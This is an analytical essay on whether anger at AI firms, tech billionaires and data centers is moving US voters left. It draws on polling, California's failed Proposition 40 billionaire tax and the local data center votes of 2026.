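Telling people that machines caused layoffs may change how they react, but it does not reliably keep them from blaming immigrants. In Ladreit's experiment, when an article gave no cause for layoffs, people who said they had once lost work to robots or foreign competition supported tariffs and limits on immigration more than others did. That difference disappeared when the article attributed the layoffs to machines. But Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz in which participants chose to lay off more immigrant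 workers when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

### Why AI may have different effects

AI also affects writers, programmers, analysts and administrators, most of whom industrial robots never threatened. GZERO Media says young graduates are already suffering the most in the job market, and expects white-collar professionals to become politically pivotal as companies adopt AI.

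Many of these workers are unlikely to support the radical right. Anelli and colleagues note that European left-wing parties have attracted professionals in social and cultural jobs largely through the parties' liberal values. In the US, college graduates have moved towards the Democrats. If such people lose their jobs to AI, their anger may appear first as support for more radical candidates in Democratic primaries, which wouldn't show up in a comparison of the two parties' votes in November.

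However, UK workers with middle and high levels of education benefited economically from digitalization between 1997 and 2017, according to a study summarized by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues in *Automation and AI Research Project*. Those who benefited became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. This fits Lall's finding that highly exposed workers in Western Europe lean to the mainstream right. Whether AI helps the left may therefore depend on whether office workers keep gaining from it.

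Unions could also affect which way voters move, since very bad news about automation made workers in Golin and Rauh's experiment more interested in belonging to one. If office workers organized in large numbers, they would have the kind of link to the left that factory workers lost. But few private-sector office workers in the US belong to a union now.

### Socialism and big business in Gallup's polls

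Gallup has asked Americans about socialism, capitalism and big business since 2010, so its polls can show whether opinions changed before or after the AI boom. *Socialism's Positive Rating Tops 40% for First Time* (Saad, 2026) reports that 43% of Americans viewed socialism positively in August 2026, a share that had never exceeded 39% before. Socialism remained less popular than capitalism but was now more popular than big business.

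Opinion of big business began to fall much earlier. According to Gallup's *Image of Capitalism Slips to 54% in U.S.*, the share with a positive view peaked at 58% in 2012 and fell to 52% by 2019 and 37% by 2025. The published changes imply about 46% in 2021 and 35% in 2026. Roughly half of the fall since 2012 came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share fell another nine points between 2021 and 2025, a period that also included high inflation and Trump's return to office.

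Democrats' opinion of socialism also improved too early for AI to be the reason. The share with a positive view rose from 50% in 2010 to about two-thirds by 2019 and has stayed there, at 66% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Neither the spread of chatbots nor the backlash against data centers has visibly changed it.

The rise in 2026 came entirely from independents, whose positive rating of socialism rose from 37% to 45% in a year. Their rating of big business fell from 36% to a record low of 32%. These shifts are the best evidence in the series for the revolt view, because they happened as the backlash grew and among people who do not simply follow the Democratic Party.

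It is still only one survey. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 adults for these polls, and with samples of that size, chance could produce a four-point difference between two years. Perhaps 400 of those adults would be independents, for whom chance could produce a difference of about seven points, just under the eight that Saad reports. Who identifies as independent also changes from year to year. If some disappointed Democrats began calling themselves independents, independents' opinion of socialism would improve without anyone changing their mind about it, though this could not explain a rise among the whole public.

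Economic discontent is another possible cause. Axios' *Americans give capitalism its lowest ever rating in new Gallup survey* (2025) linked the previous year's results to inflation and a stagnating job market. Gallup's questions about economic systems don't mention AI, so they can't separate the two explanations. It would help to know whether the independents who became more positive about socialism were also the most hostile to AI firms.

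In December 2025, Gallup asked a separate sample to describe the strengths and faults of capitalism and socialism in their own words. FOX 10 Phoenix's *New study shows how Americans feel on free enterprise, capitalism and socialism* (2026) reports that 23% criticized capitalism for benefiting the wealthy at others' expense or creating inequality, and 21% mentioned corporate power, monopolies or market abuse. Populists who attack tech billionaires are therefore using complaints that many people already have. But these complaints do not necessarily come with support for an alternative such as socialism. When asked what was good about socialism, 30% said "nothing" and another 15% could not name anything.

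### Elon Musk and the Wisconsin court race

The April 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court election is the clearest case of a tech billionaire becoming a campaign issue. Elon Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million supporting the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel, and Musk personally handed $1 million checks to two voters in Green Bay. Democrats made opposition to Musk central to their campaign, and the liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, won by 10 points in a state that Trump had carried five months earlier.

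However, the liberal candidate in the state's 2023 court election had won by 11 points without Musk as an opponent. Abortion was a central issue in both races, and both decided which side controlled the court. Musk may still have made a difference, because turnout was much higher in 2025 and the larger electorate might otherwise have been more favorable to Schimel. The comparison doesn't support a huge anti-Musk swing, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

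Musk was also running Trump's effort to cut the federal workforce at the time. A voter could oppose Musk as a symbol of those cuts, as Trump's ally or as an outsider trying to buy a court seat, without any opinion on technology companies, so the result doesn't separate these motives from anger at the tech industry.

Not everyone who rejected Musk's candidate moved left. On the same day, about 63% of voters approved a requirement to show photo ID at the polls, which Republicans had put on the ballot. Since Crawford won 55%, at least one voter in six must have backed both her and the ID rule.

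### Rallies, rent and democratic socialists

In February 2025 Bernie Sanders began the "Fighting Oligarchy" rallies, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez soon joined him. By the organizers' counts, the rallies in Denver and Los Angeles each drew more than 30,000 people. Sanders often described Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg sitting near Trump at the inauguration, using these technology executives as new examples in an old argument about billionaires.

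The crowds show that many people were enthusiastic, but not that the rallies persuaded anyone new. The flat Gallup figures for Democrats suggest that Sanders was mostly speaking to people who already agreed with him. Rallies can still matter by recruiting volunteers and candidates, which opinion polls don't measure.

Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, won the New York mayoral election that November with just over half the vote. His main promises were a rent freeze for about a million regulated apartments, free buses and free childcare, to be funded by higher taxes on companies and on incomes above $1 million. The program was redistributive but had little to do with AI. In exit polls, more than half of voters named the cost of living as the most important issue facing the city.

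Several billionaires spent heavily to stop Mamdani. The best known were Michael Bloomberg, who made his fortune in financial data and news, and the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman. If their spending helped Mamdani, that would be evidence of anger at the rich in general, which did not depend on AI.

Mamdani's victory is also weak evidence that voters wanted socialism in particular. On the same day, Abigail Spanberger in Virginia and Mikie Sherrill in New Jersey, moderate Democrats who also campaigned on living costs, each won their race for governor by more than 10 points. High prices under an unpopular president seem to have helped very different kinds of Democrats, as the common-cause view predicts.

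Technology played a larger part in some of the 2026 primaries. Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who backed a data center moratorium, narrowly lost in Wisconsin. She could have done this well without moving any voters left, since about two-thirds of Democrats already view socialism positively. Data centers may have helped her by giving those voters a local cause and a reason to turn out.

Since the winner also wanted to regulate data centers, voters worried about them did not have to choose a socialist. Evidence that technology mattered would have to show that Hong won a larger share of the vote in places with proposed data centers than in places without them that had similar rents, incomes and past support for left-wing candidates.

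### Conservatives against AI firms

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has become one of the most prominent Republican critics of AI firms. He has worked with Democrats on bills to require government testing of advanced AI and to keep AI companions (chatbots designed to act as friends or partners) away from children. Winsor names Hawley as a possible 2028 presidential contender who could take the issue from the Democrats.

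Many religious conservatives think about AI first in terms of human dignity, family and children. In May 2025, two evangelical leaders who supported Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to the president urging caution about advanced AI. Someone who objects to a chatbot because it imitates human love has no particular reason to want a wealth tax, since taxing the chatbot's owner wouldn't change the chatbot. A ban or an age limit would address the objection much better.

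Gallup's figures suggest that many Republicans have soured on big business without becoming fonder of socialism. The share of Republicans with a positive view of big business fell from 78% in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Only 14% viewed socialism positively in 2025, a smaller share than in 2010. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that anger at corporations naturally leads left.

Religious criticism of AI sometimes includes economic demands. Hawley has also co-sponsored a bill to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, which would help low-paid workers at employers' expense but would not tax anyone's fortune or give the public a share in AI companies. Pope Leo XIV has criticized the gap between executives' and workers' pay, and he cited AI as one reason for choosing the name of a pope known for defending industrial workers.

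Unlike Democrats, Republicans who attack AI firms also have to explain why their own party's president helped those firms. Trump has favored faster AI development and lighter regulation, and GZERO Media describes Republican candidates as walking a "political tightrope" between supporting that agenda and responding to voters' worries about costs. This problem should shrink when Trump leaves office.

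### Whether voters need a leader first

Voters in both parties have similar worries about AI, so people who disagree about it have not yet moved into opposing parties. Some analysts think such a shift requires a leader. Noah Daponte-Smith of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that AI would be "background music" in the 2026 campaign, making economic anxiety worse without dominating the debate. He suggested watching for a "political entrepreneur" who makes AI central to one party, as Trump did with trade.

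Trade is a useful comparison because Republican leaders generally supported free trade before 2016. Trump appealed to angry people in declining industrial areas, blamed foreign competitors and immigrants, and made tariffs a test of party loyalty. Many Republican voters changed their view of trade agreements during that campaign. On this account, either party could have used the grievance behind the robot studies' results, and Trump used it first.

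If that is right, current polls are a poor guide to how anger at AI will affect politics. A Democrat who tied it to billionaires could turn it into support for redistribution, while a Republican could tie it to concerns about children, religion or the liberal politics of Silicon Valley. Voters who trust either leader might then adopt the rest of that leader's program, even if they had never connected AI with taxes.

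The Democratic strategists Winsor interviewed want their party to move first. Alex Jacquez, who advised Sanders' 2020 campaign, called trust on AI "a true jump ball", and Adam Carlson of Zenith Research said, "Democrats are blowing this." They blamed big money, timid leaders, campaigns' short-term incentives and an attachment to market-friendly economics. Several expected 2028 to be the "AI election" and thought the party was unprepared.

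These strategists are not neutral, since they favor a more populist party and Alyssa Cass had advised Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who made AI regulation a central issue. They also overlook that candidates can reasonably be cautious because voters rank AI low among their concerns. A candidate with limited money for advertising may do better talking about rent or health care. And if a Republican opponent can promise the same protections for children, the issue may not win many votes.

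But candidates who wait for AI to become important may be too late to shape how voters see it. A few speeches probably won't be enough either. The single statements that Battiston and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on policy views two months later, whereas Trump campaigned on trade for more than a year and then acted on it for four years as president.

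## Polls on sharing AI wealth and the California billionaire tax vote

In a June 2026 poll, more than two-thirds of Americans said they would make AI companies give half their stock to the public. That November, voters in heavily Democratic California rejected a much milder measure, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth that had led in the polls until late September. On the same ballot, they made higher income taxes on top earners permanent, so they had not turned against taxing the rich in general. There is little evidence that opinions of AI decided either vote.

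### Half the stock of AI companies

The June poll asked about Bernie Sanders' public ownership bill. The bill would require companies to transfer stock to the government, including voting shares, and give it seats on their boards, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). OpenAI's rival idea, the Public Wealth Fund, could start with shares that companies donate.

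If a company with 100 shares had to issue another 100 to the public fund, every existing shareholder's stake would halve. Those shareholders include pension funds and workers' retirement accounts, as Axios' *Pro Rata* points out. The bill also covers data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, so it would apply to parts of Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

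Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whether they supported a bill to require AI companies to hand over half their stock to a publicly owned fund. A random half read that Sanders had proposed it, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with Sanders' name and 69% without it. Five points is about the largest gap that chance would usually produce with samples of this size, so Sanders' name may not have affected overall support. Among Republicans, however, support was 48% with the name and 59% without it.

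The question had no "unsure" option, so people had to either support or oppose the proposal. Many people chose "unsure" on other AI policy questions in the same survey that allowed it. For example, 35% were unsure whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in disputes over safety. If 35% had also been unsure about the stock transfer, and the rest had split in the same proportions as the actual respondents, support would have been 45%, which is more than the roughly 20% opposed but not "most Americans."

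The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* warns that asking whether firms should be "forced" to transfer stock could affect the answers, but the question used the milder word "require". The article's stronger point is that redistribution tends to poll better in the abstract than when people hear the details.

The transfer had 69% support, but only 37% of respondents said AI companies do more harm than good, compared with 51% for social media companies and 75% for tobacco companies. So at least 32 percentage points of the support came from people who did not think AI companies were harmful on balance. Some of them may simply have liked the idea of owning a share of a growing industry.

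Hostility to AI companies does not explain the age gap in support either. When Sanders' name was left out of the question, 81% of adults under 30 supported the transfer, compared with 62% of those aged 65 and over. But young adults were only five points more likely to say AI companies do more harm than good.

The survey also lets readers directly compare safety rules and redistribution. The party figures come from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

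| Proposal | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies publish safety test results | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Require independent review before release | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Let the government block a risky AI system | 81% | 83% | 80% |
| Transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund (no sponsor named) | 69% | 82% | 59% |

The parties agree almost completely on rules but differ by 23 points on public ownership, which is close to what the narrow view predicts. But that view does not explain well why support for a socialist senator's idea is as high as 59% among Republicans. That support may be soft, since only 21% of all respondents strongly supported the transfer when they did not know whose idea it was.

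### Older views about taxing the rich

Most Americans wanted rich people to pay more tax long before they worried about AI. Gallup has asked since 1992 whether upper-income people pay too much, too little or their fair share of federal taxes. The share answering "too little" was at its highest, 77%, in 1992, before most Americans had used the internet. It fell to 55% in 2010 and was about 60% for most of the following decade.

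Hostility to billionaires as such was less common. Pew asked in 2020 and 2021 whether it was good or bad for the country that some people have fortunes of a billion dollars or more. The share who said it was bad rose from 23% to 29% among all adults and from 39% to 50% among those under 30. In both years, a majority of all adults said it was neither good nor bad. Many young adults already had a negative view of billionaires before ChatGPT was released, which may help explain why so many of them like Sanders' plan.

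A person can also support taxes on the rich because someone else would pay them. Public Policy Institute of California (2026) found in May that 54% of the state's likely voters would back a one-time tax on billionaires. In the same survey, majorities preferred lower taxes and fewer state services. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that likely voters wanted California to replace lost federal funding but were not willing to pay higher taxes themselves. A billionaire tax would raise money that almost none of them would have to pay, so they could support it without being angry at technology companies.

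Public opinion in Massachusetts is similarly mixed. Voters there narrowly approved an extra tax on incomes above $1 million in 2022. Yet in four polls collected in Ballotpedia's *2026 ballot measure polls* (2026), between 58% and 75% of respondents supported cutting the state's general income tax rate from 5% to 4%. Support was highest when the pollster described the change as "effectively a 20% income tax cut".

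### What Proposition 40 would have done

A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, put the California tax on the ballot as Proposition 40. The state has a little over 200 billionaires. Those worth at least $1.1 billion would have paid 5% of their whole fortune, not only the part above $1 billion, according to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*. A person with $2 billion would have owed $100 million. The rate rose from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion to avoid a sudden jump at the threshold.

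The tax would have covered company shares and most other assets. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire tax explained* lists exemptions, including real estate and certain pensions and retirement accounts. About 90% of the money would have gone to health care to offset federal cuts, and the rest to education and food assistance.

The measure applied to anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote, so moving away after that date would not have avoided the tax. Opponents would probably have challenged this rule in court.

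### How the lead disappeared

The tax led in every public poll listed below until October. The figures come from Ballotpedia, PPIC, NBC Palm Springs' *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds* (2026), Political Wire's *Voters Back a Billionaire Tax, but Falls Short of Majority* (2026) and Main Street Independent's *PPIC poll shows 52% of likely voters opposing Proposition 40* (2026). The last row is the Associated Press count on November 9, as reported in Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (2026). For the August and PPIC polls, the undecided share is 100% minus the other two shares.

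| Poll or vote (2026) | Who answered | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrin Center and Politico, March | Registered voters | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| Berkeley IGS, March | Registered voters | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| PPIC, May | Likely voters | 54% | Not given | Not given |
| Berkeley IGS, August | Registered or likely (reports unclear) | 48% | 41% | 11% |
| PPIC, early September | Likely voters | 52% | 46% | 2% |
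| NBC, late September | Likely voters | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| PPIC, mid-October | Likely voters | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| Election, count on November 9 | Voters | 47.2% | 52.8% | None |

The drop between the two Berkeley polls may partly reflect a difference in who was counted. The March sample was about 5,000 registered voters, many of whom would not vote in November. KALW's *Poll* (2026) described the August result as a majority of likely voters, but 48% is not a majority, so it isn't clear which group the figure covers.

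Another question in the August poll shows how much results can differ between registered and likely voters. *Tabulations Reporting California Registered Voters About the Impact that Different Candidate Descriptors* (DiCamillo, 2026) reports that registered voters split evenly on a candidate who called themselves a Democratic socialist, with 38% more inclined to support the candidate and 38% less inclined. Among likely voters, 36% were more inclined and 45% less. The lead for Proposition 40 shrank by 12 points between March and August, from 19 to seven. If the August lead was measured among likely voters, and the two groups differed by the same nine points as on the socialism question, the change in who was counted would account for most of that fall.

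The PPIC polls are a better guide because they all surveyed likely voters. Support was 54% in May and 52% in early September, then fell to 46% in mid-October while opposition rose from 46% to 52%. If each poll had about 1,000 likely voters, the fall was probably too large to be due to chance.

In the March Berkeley poll, 15% were undecided. If all of them had voted no and every supporter had voted yes, the tax would have passed by 52% to 48%. So unless the poll overstated support, some supporters must have changed their minds or stayed at home. But undecided voters could account for most of the 20-point rise in opposition between March and November.

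The late September NBC poll allows a simpler explanation, that most undecided voters ended up voting no. If the 14% who were undecided had split evenly, the tax would have passed with 55%. If they had all voted no, it would have lost 52% to 48%, almost exactly the actual result. It would be unusual for all of them to vote no, but not for most of them to, because a voter who is unsure about a ballot measure can keep the current law by voting no.

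PPIC found hardly anyone undecided in early September but still recorded a swing against the tax over the next six weeks. The two sets of polls may reflect the same people with weak preferences, who might say "undecided" to one pollster and "yes" to another, then vote no after hearing the arguments. There were many such voters. In an August survey by TelevisaUnivision (2026), 48% of Hispanic likely voters were undecided on Proposition 40 or not yet definite about their choice. TelevisaUnivision, a Spanish-language broadcaster, sells advertising, so it had a reason to emphasize how many voters were persuadable, but its finding fits the polls as a whole.

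Support for the tax fell by about five points from the March Berkeley poll and seven from PPIC's May poll, a modest loss given that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The drop was enough to defeat the measure because support had never been far above half.

### The opponents' $378 million

Hwang reports that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the tax. Google co-founder Sergey Brin was the largest known donor. He gave $102 million to a committee called Building a Better California, according to Wallace (2026, *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax*). The committee spent more than $300 million, including some to promote two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42.

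The $378 million comes to about $37 for every vote counted by November 9. (Proposition 42 then had about 450,000 more yes votes than Proposition 40 and a yes share 4.4 points higher, which implies roughly 10 million counted votes on each.) The tax was losing by nearly 600,000 votes, so it would have passed if about 300,000 people had switched from no to yes. Advertising on this scale could plausibly have changed that many votes.

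However, the size of the spending doesn't show that it worked. Supporters expected the tax to raise about $100 billion, so for the billionaires as a group, $378 million was worth spending even if they expected it to increase the chance of defeating the tax by only 0.4 percentage points.

Advertising may have contributed to the fall in support in PPIC's polls, but its timing is hard to establish. Committees formed specifically to oppose Proposition 40 had reported only $11.3 million by August 2, compared with $31.4 million for the supporters' committee, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). These figures exclude Building a Better California, which had raised more than $118 million by the time the tax qualified for the ballot, according to California Insider's *California billionaire tax qualifies for November ballot*. If most of the advertising ran in September and October,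 it coincided with the fall in support, but other events in the last two months of the campaign could also explain the change.

The three measures also had different results. Building a Better California wanted Proposition 40 to fail and the two rival measures to pass, but voters rejected Proposition 41. Money seems to have been more useful for raising doubts about a new law than for winning approval of one.

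### Governor Newsom and a divided party

Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, opposed the tax from early on and tried to negotiate it off the ballot. His spokesperson said Newsom wanted the rich to pay their fair share but called Proposition 40 a "poorly designed state-only measure" that would take money from schools and clinics. The California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood's California organization also opposed the tax. The state Democratic Party, Sanders and Ro Khanna endorsed it.

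This probably mattered because the measure needed nearly united support from Democrats. A Democratic voter who disliked billionaires could vote no on the advice of a teachers' union or a governor they trusted, without changing their opinion of the rich.

Newsom had helped defeat a similar measure in 2022. Proposition 30 would have added 1.75 percentage points to the tax on income above $2 million, mainly to pay for electric vehicles, charging stations and wildfire programs. Public support fell after Newsom appeared in an advertisement against it, according to a CalMatters report published by Lookout. The measure lost with 42.4% of the vote. In KQED's *Why California's eco-friendly, tax-the-rich electorate killed Prop. 30*, Mary Creasman, who campaigned for the measure, said Newsom's role "100%" contributed to the defeat, but she also blamed what she called "lies" by opponents.

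Proposition 40 did almost five points better than Proposition 30, despite facing a far more expensive opposition campaign. Growing anger at tech billionaires could explain the gap, but so could any of three other differences. The state Democratic Party backed the 2026 tax, health care has wider appeal than electric cars, and 2026 was a very good year for Democrats.

In both campaigns, Newsom and many billionaires were on the same side, so neither result shows the separate effect of the governor's position or the billionaires' money. A tax on which he and the billionaires disagreed would be a better test.

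### The rival measure

Billionaires opposed the tax and also helped put Proposition 42 on the ballot. This constitutional amendment bans new state taxes on personal property, including business interests, intellectual property and financial assets. Even with a majority, Proposition 40, the tax measure, would have been void if either rival measure had won more votes. On the November 9 count, it would have had to beat Proposition 42's 51.6%, which means gaining at least 4.4 points rather than the 2.8 needed to reach 50%.

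Supporters presented Proposition 42 as protection for ordinary savers. Firefighters' and police unions promoted it in advertisements about pensions and retirement accounts, although billionaires provided $159 million of the funding, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*. Proposition 40 would have taxed retirement savings only in billionaires' accounts worth more than $10 million. So people may have voted for Proposition 42 out of worry about their pensions rather than sympathy for billionaires.

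LAist's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026) reported that in September, 52% of likely voters backed the billionaire tax while also favoring the measures that could cancel it. Some of those voters may not have known that the measures conflicted with the tax. Others may have wanted to tax billionaires once and then protect their own savings from taxes.

Proposition 42's lead shrank as counting went on. It had 54% with nearly 60% of the expected vote counted, and 51.6% on November 10 with about 83% counted, so about 45% of the ballots counted in between favored it. If the remaining ballots had split the same way, it would have finished at about 50.5%.

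If Proposition 42 takes effect, it will mostly constrain the state legislature, which could otherwise have written a different tax on assets. Voters could still approve a wealth tax by amending the constitution again. Proposition 40 was itself partly a constitutional amendment, so that requirement is not entirely new. Congress could also still pass the national wealth tax that Sanders and Khanna want. Still, the outcome runs against Dario Amodei's warning that billionaires who resist a good tax will get a worse one, because those in California defeated the tax and probably won a ban on similar ones.

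### Whether billionaires would leave

Opponents' main economic argument was that billionaires would leave and California would lose their income tax payments. Some had already left. Brin and Larry Page, Google's other co-founder, began moving out before the January 1 deadline, and Brin bought a $42 million house on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe, according to *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* (Croucher, 2026).

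Experts disagreed about the cost by more than $100 billion.

| Who made the estimate | Money from the tax | Effect on income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Saez and co-authors, who helped to design the tax | About $100 billion | Minor losses |
| Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan budget adviser | Tens of billions of dollars | Losses probably under $1 billion a year |
| Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros of the Hoover Institution | About $30 billion | Losses large enough to leave the state $38.9 billion worse off |

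The Hoover estimate implies about $69 billion in lost income tax. Wallace reports that Hoover economists put billionaires' state income tax payments at between $3.3 billion and $5.8 billion a year. At those rates, all of California's billionaires together would take roughly 12 to 21 years to pay $69 billion. Only some of them would leave, so the estimate depends on those who do staying away for decades. The estimate from Saez and co-authors has the opposite weakness, because it depends on most of the fortunes remaining subject to the tax. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) had no stake in the outcome, and its estimate suggests that the tax would have raised much more than it cost.

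Evidence from Scandinavia also points to modest losses. Croucher describes a study in which each one-percentage-point rise in the top wealth tax rate reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% and had very little effect on investment. But those were annual taxes in countries that are harder to leave than California.

The residency rule weakened the argument further. The tax did not reach people who had left California before January 1, and people who left later would have owed it anyway. A no vote in November could not undo the earlier departures, only reassure everyone else that California would not tax their wealth again. Fear of another wealth tax is reasonable, but it is a less dramatic concern than the campaign suggested.

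Fear that wealthy taxpayers would leave can't fully explain the defeat, because voters favored the tax even in a poll that raised this concern. Respondents to the March Berkeley poll read that many of the highest-paying taxpayers "may choose to leave the state to avoid the tax", along with the case in favor, and 52% supported it. Support was about the same in early polls whose published questions did not include the argument about departures. Hearing that argument repeatedly from a Democratic governor may have been more persuasive than reading it once in a survey.

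Conflicting estimates could also have hurt the tax without convincing anyone that it would lose money. Croucher suggests that when experts can't agree whether a tax would make the state richer or poorer, "no" looks like the safer vote. This would fit the evidence that most voters who were unsure in September ended up opposed.

### Why a tax on high incomes passed

On the same day, Californians approved Proposition 3, which permanently extends the higher income tax rates on individuals earning more than $371,000. Those rates were due to expire in 2031. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) counts five tax questions on the ballot.

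Proposition 3 raises $5 billion to $15 billion a year, according to the California Secretary of State's *Prop 3*. Over ten years that is $50 billion to $150 billion, comparable to what supporters hoped the billionaire tax would raise. Proposition 3 also affects far more people. Voters were willing to take a great deal of money from the top 2% of earners but not to impose the billionaire tax on the state's 200 or so richest people.

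Taxing income instead of wealth may explain the result, since income is easier to measure and taxing it doesn't require valuing private companies. But the state's earlier votes suggest another reason.

| Measure | What it would tax | New or existing tax | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 55 (2016) | Incomes above $250,000 | Existing, extended for 12 years | 63.3% |
| Proposition 30 (2022) | Incomes above $2 million | New | 42.4% |
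| Proposition 3 (2026) | Incomes above $371,000 | Existing, made permanent | Passed |
| Proposition 40 (2026) | Wealth of $1 billion or more | New | 47.2% |

Proposition 30 was an income tax and did worse than the wealth tax. The two measures that passed kept rates that rich people had already been paying for years, so the warnings were less frightening to voters.

Endorsements also differed, with the teachers' union and Planned Parenthood both supporting Proposition 3 and opposing Proposition 40. Voters have approved new taxes when leading Democrats supported them. In 2012, they passed the temporary increases that Proposition 55 later extended, after Governor Jerry Brown campaigned for them. With so few votes to compare, there is no way to tell how much each of these differences mattered.

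Some California voters have also approved a new tax aimed at executives. In November 2020, about 65% of San Francisco voters backed an extra tax on companies whose top executive earns more than 100 times as much as their typical local worker. The vote took place two years before ChatGPT's release, so anger at AI does not explain the result.

### Did opinions of AI affect the vote?

Proposition 40 should have been a good opportunity for voters to show anger at tech owners. The AI boom had helped California's billionaires increase their fortunes by 144% between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates Croucher cites. Brin, Page, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang together held about 40% of the state's billionaire wealth. Tech billionaires also paid for much of the opposition to the measure.

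Yet supporters mostly campaigned on health care. Signs at an October rally read "Save Lives. Tax Billionaires." A voter could back the tax to keep a clinic open without having an opinion about AI. The vote would have been a clearer test of the revolt view if the campaign had been about AI.

San Francisco and Los Angeles counties supported the tax, while Santa Clara County, the center of Silicon Valley, rejected it. Party doesn't explain the difference between Los Angeles and Santa Clara, since Santa Clara gave Kamala Harris a slightly larger share of its vote in 2024. Santa Clara's residents are richer, however, and many work for companies whose founders would have paid the tax. They may have been protecting their jobs and stock, or they may have had a higher opinion of the founders. San Francisco also has many tech workers, but it supported the tax.

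Age differences in support for the tax are no more conclusive. KALW reports that the tax was most popular with young voters and Democrats. Young adults have also become more worried about AI, but Pew's figures show that they disliked billionaires before that worry grew.

The billionaires' spending also did not produce an obvious backlash of the kind Democrats tried to create against Elon Musk in Wisconsin. Support for the tax fell as the campaign went on. The spending may have angered some voters while the advertisements persuaded more. Many people also may not have connected the advertisements with Brin. California requires political ads to name their largest funders, but the most visible supporters of Proposition 42 were firefighters and police officers.

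Support for the tax extended well beyond people drawn to socialism. It won 47% of the vote, whereas only 36% of likely voters told the Berkeley poll that they would be more inclined to support a Democratic socialist. Still, the socialist label was only slightly more damaging than "mainstream Democrat", which made 31% of likely voters more inclined to support a candidate and 39% less inclined. That is a disadvantage of eight points, compared with nine for "Democratic socialist".

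No published poll appears to compare support for Proposition 40 among people with different opinions of AI companies or their owners. Such a poll would also have to separate the effect of distrust of AI firms from the effects of party loyalty and general distrust of big business. Pollsters may get another chance, because the health workers' union says it will try again in 2028 unless the legislature finds another way to fund health care.

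## AI firms and data centers in the 2026 midterm elections

Opponents of data centers won almost every local vote on November 3, 2026, but their anger probably changed few votes in candidate races. Democrats won both houses of Congress that day. They would probably have done well without the backlash, because prices were high and Donald Trump was unpopular. Data centers may still have mattered in some close races, and published polls can't rule that out.

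### The local votes

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counts 41 local measures and finds that the side opposing data centers won 40. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. They defeated 13 measures that favored data centers, although seven of those were only advisory. The side opposing data centers lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring a review of large developments.

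Analyst Alex Lundry's tracker lists 47 measures, with the same single exception. The two counts differ partly because the tracker includes seven pauses in Maine. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) reports that the restrictive side won about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

Areas that usually support different parties voted much alike, according to Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, whose remarks Mills reported. Restrictions had the support of 88% of voters in Morgan County, Illinois, which usually votes Republican, and 83% in Alhambra, a Democratic city near Los Angeles. In the national CBS News exit poll, 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats opposed having a data center nearby, so even a town with only Republican voters would probably have rejected one.

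The places that voted were not typical of the country. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) notes that Ohio had 21 of the measures and already had more than 200 data centers. Many of these places also had a specific project to fight. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and residents collected enough signatures to put the decision on the ballot. The 260,000 votes are also very few compared with the more than 100 million people who voted in each recent midterm.

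Even so, the unusual choice of places probably didn't inflate the margins much. The restrictive side's 73% is close to the 76% of voters nationwide who told exit pollsters they opposed a data center in their community. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of residents across Ohio favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

### Power bills, water or anger at companies

Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, describes the results as voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs". In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centers nationally, 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 25% objected to a data center in their town but not to data centers in the country as a whole. If anger at tech oligarchs were the main motive, location shouldn't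 matter this much, because the same companies profit wherever they build.

The reasons people give are mostly local too. In a survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, 23% chose higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, 15% chose harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid, and 13% water use. OpenAI paid for this survey and would presumably prefer complaints about bills to complaints about AI. However, an August survey by University of Massachusetts researchers also found mostly local reasons. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of people mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

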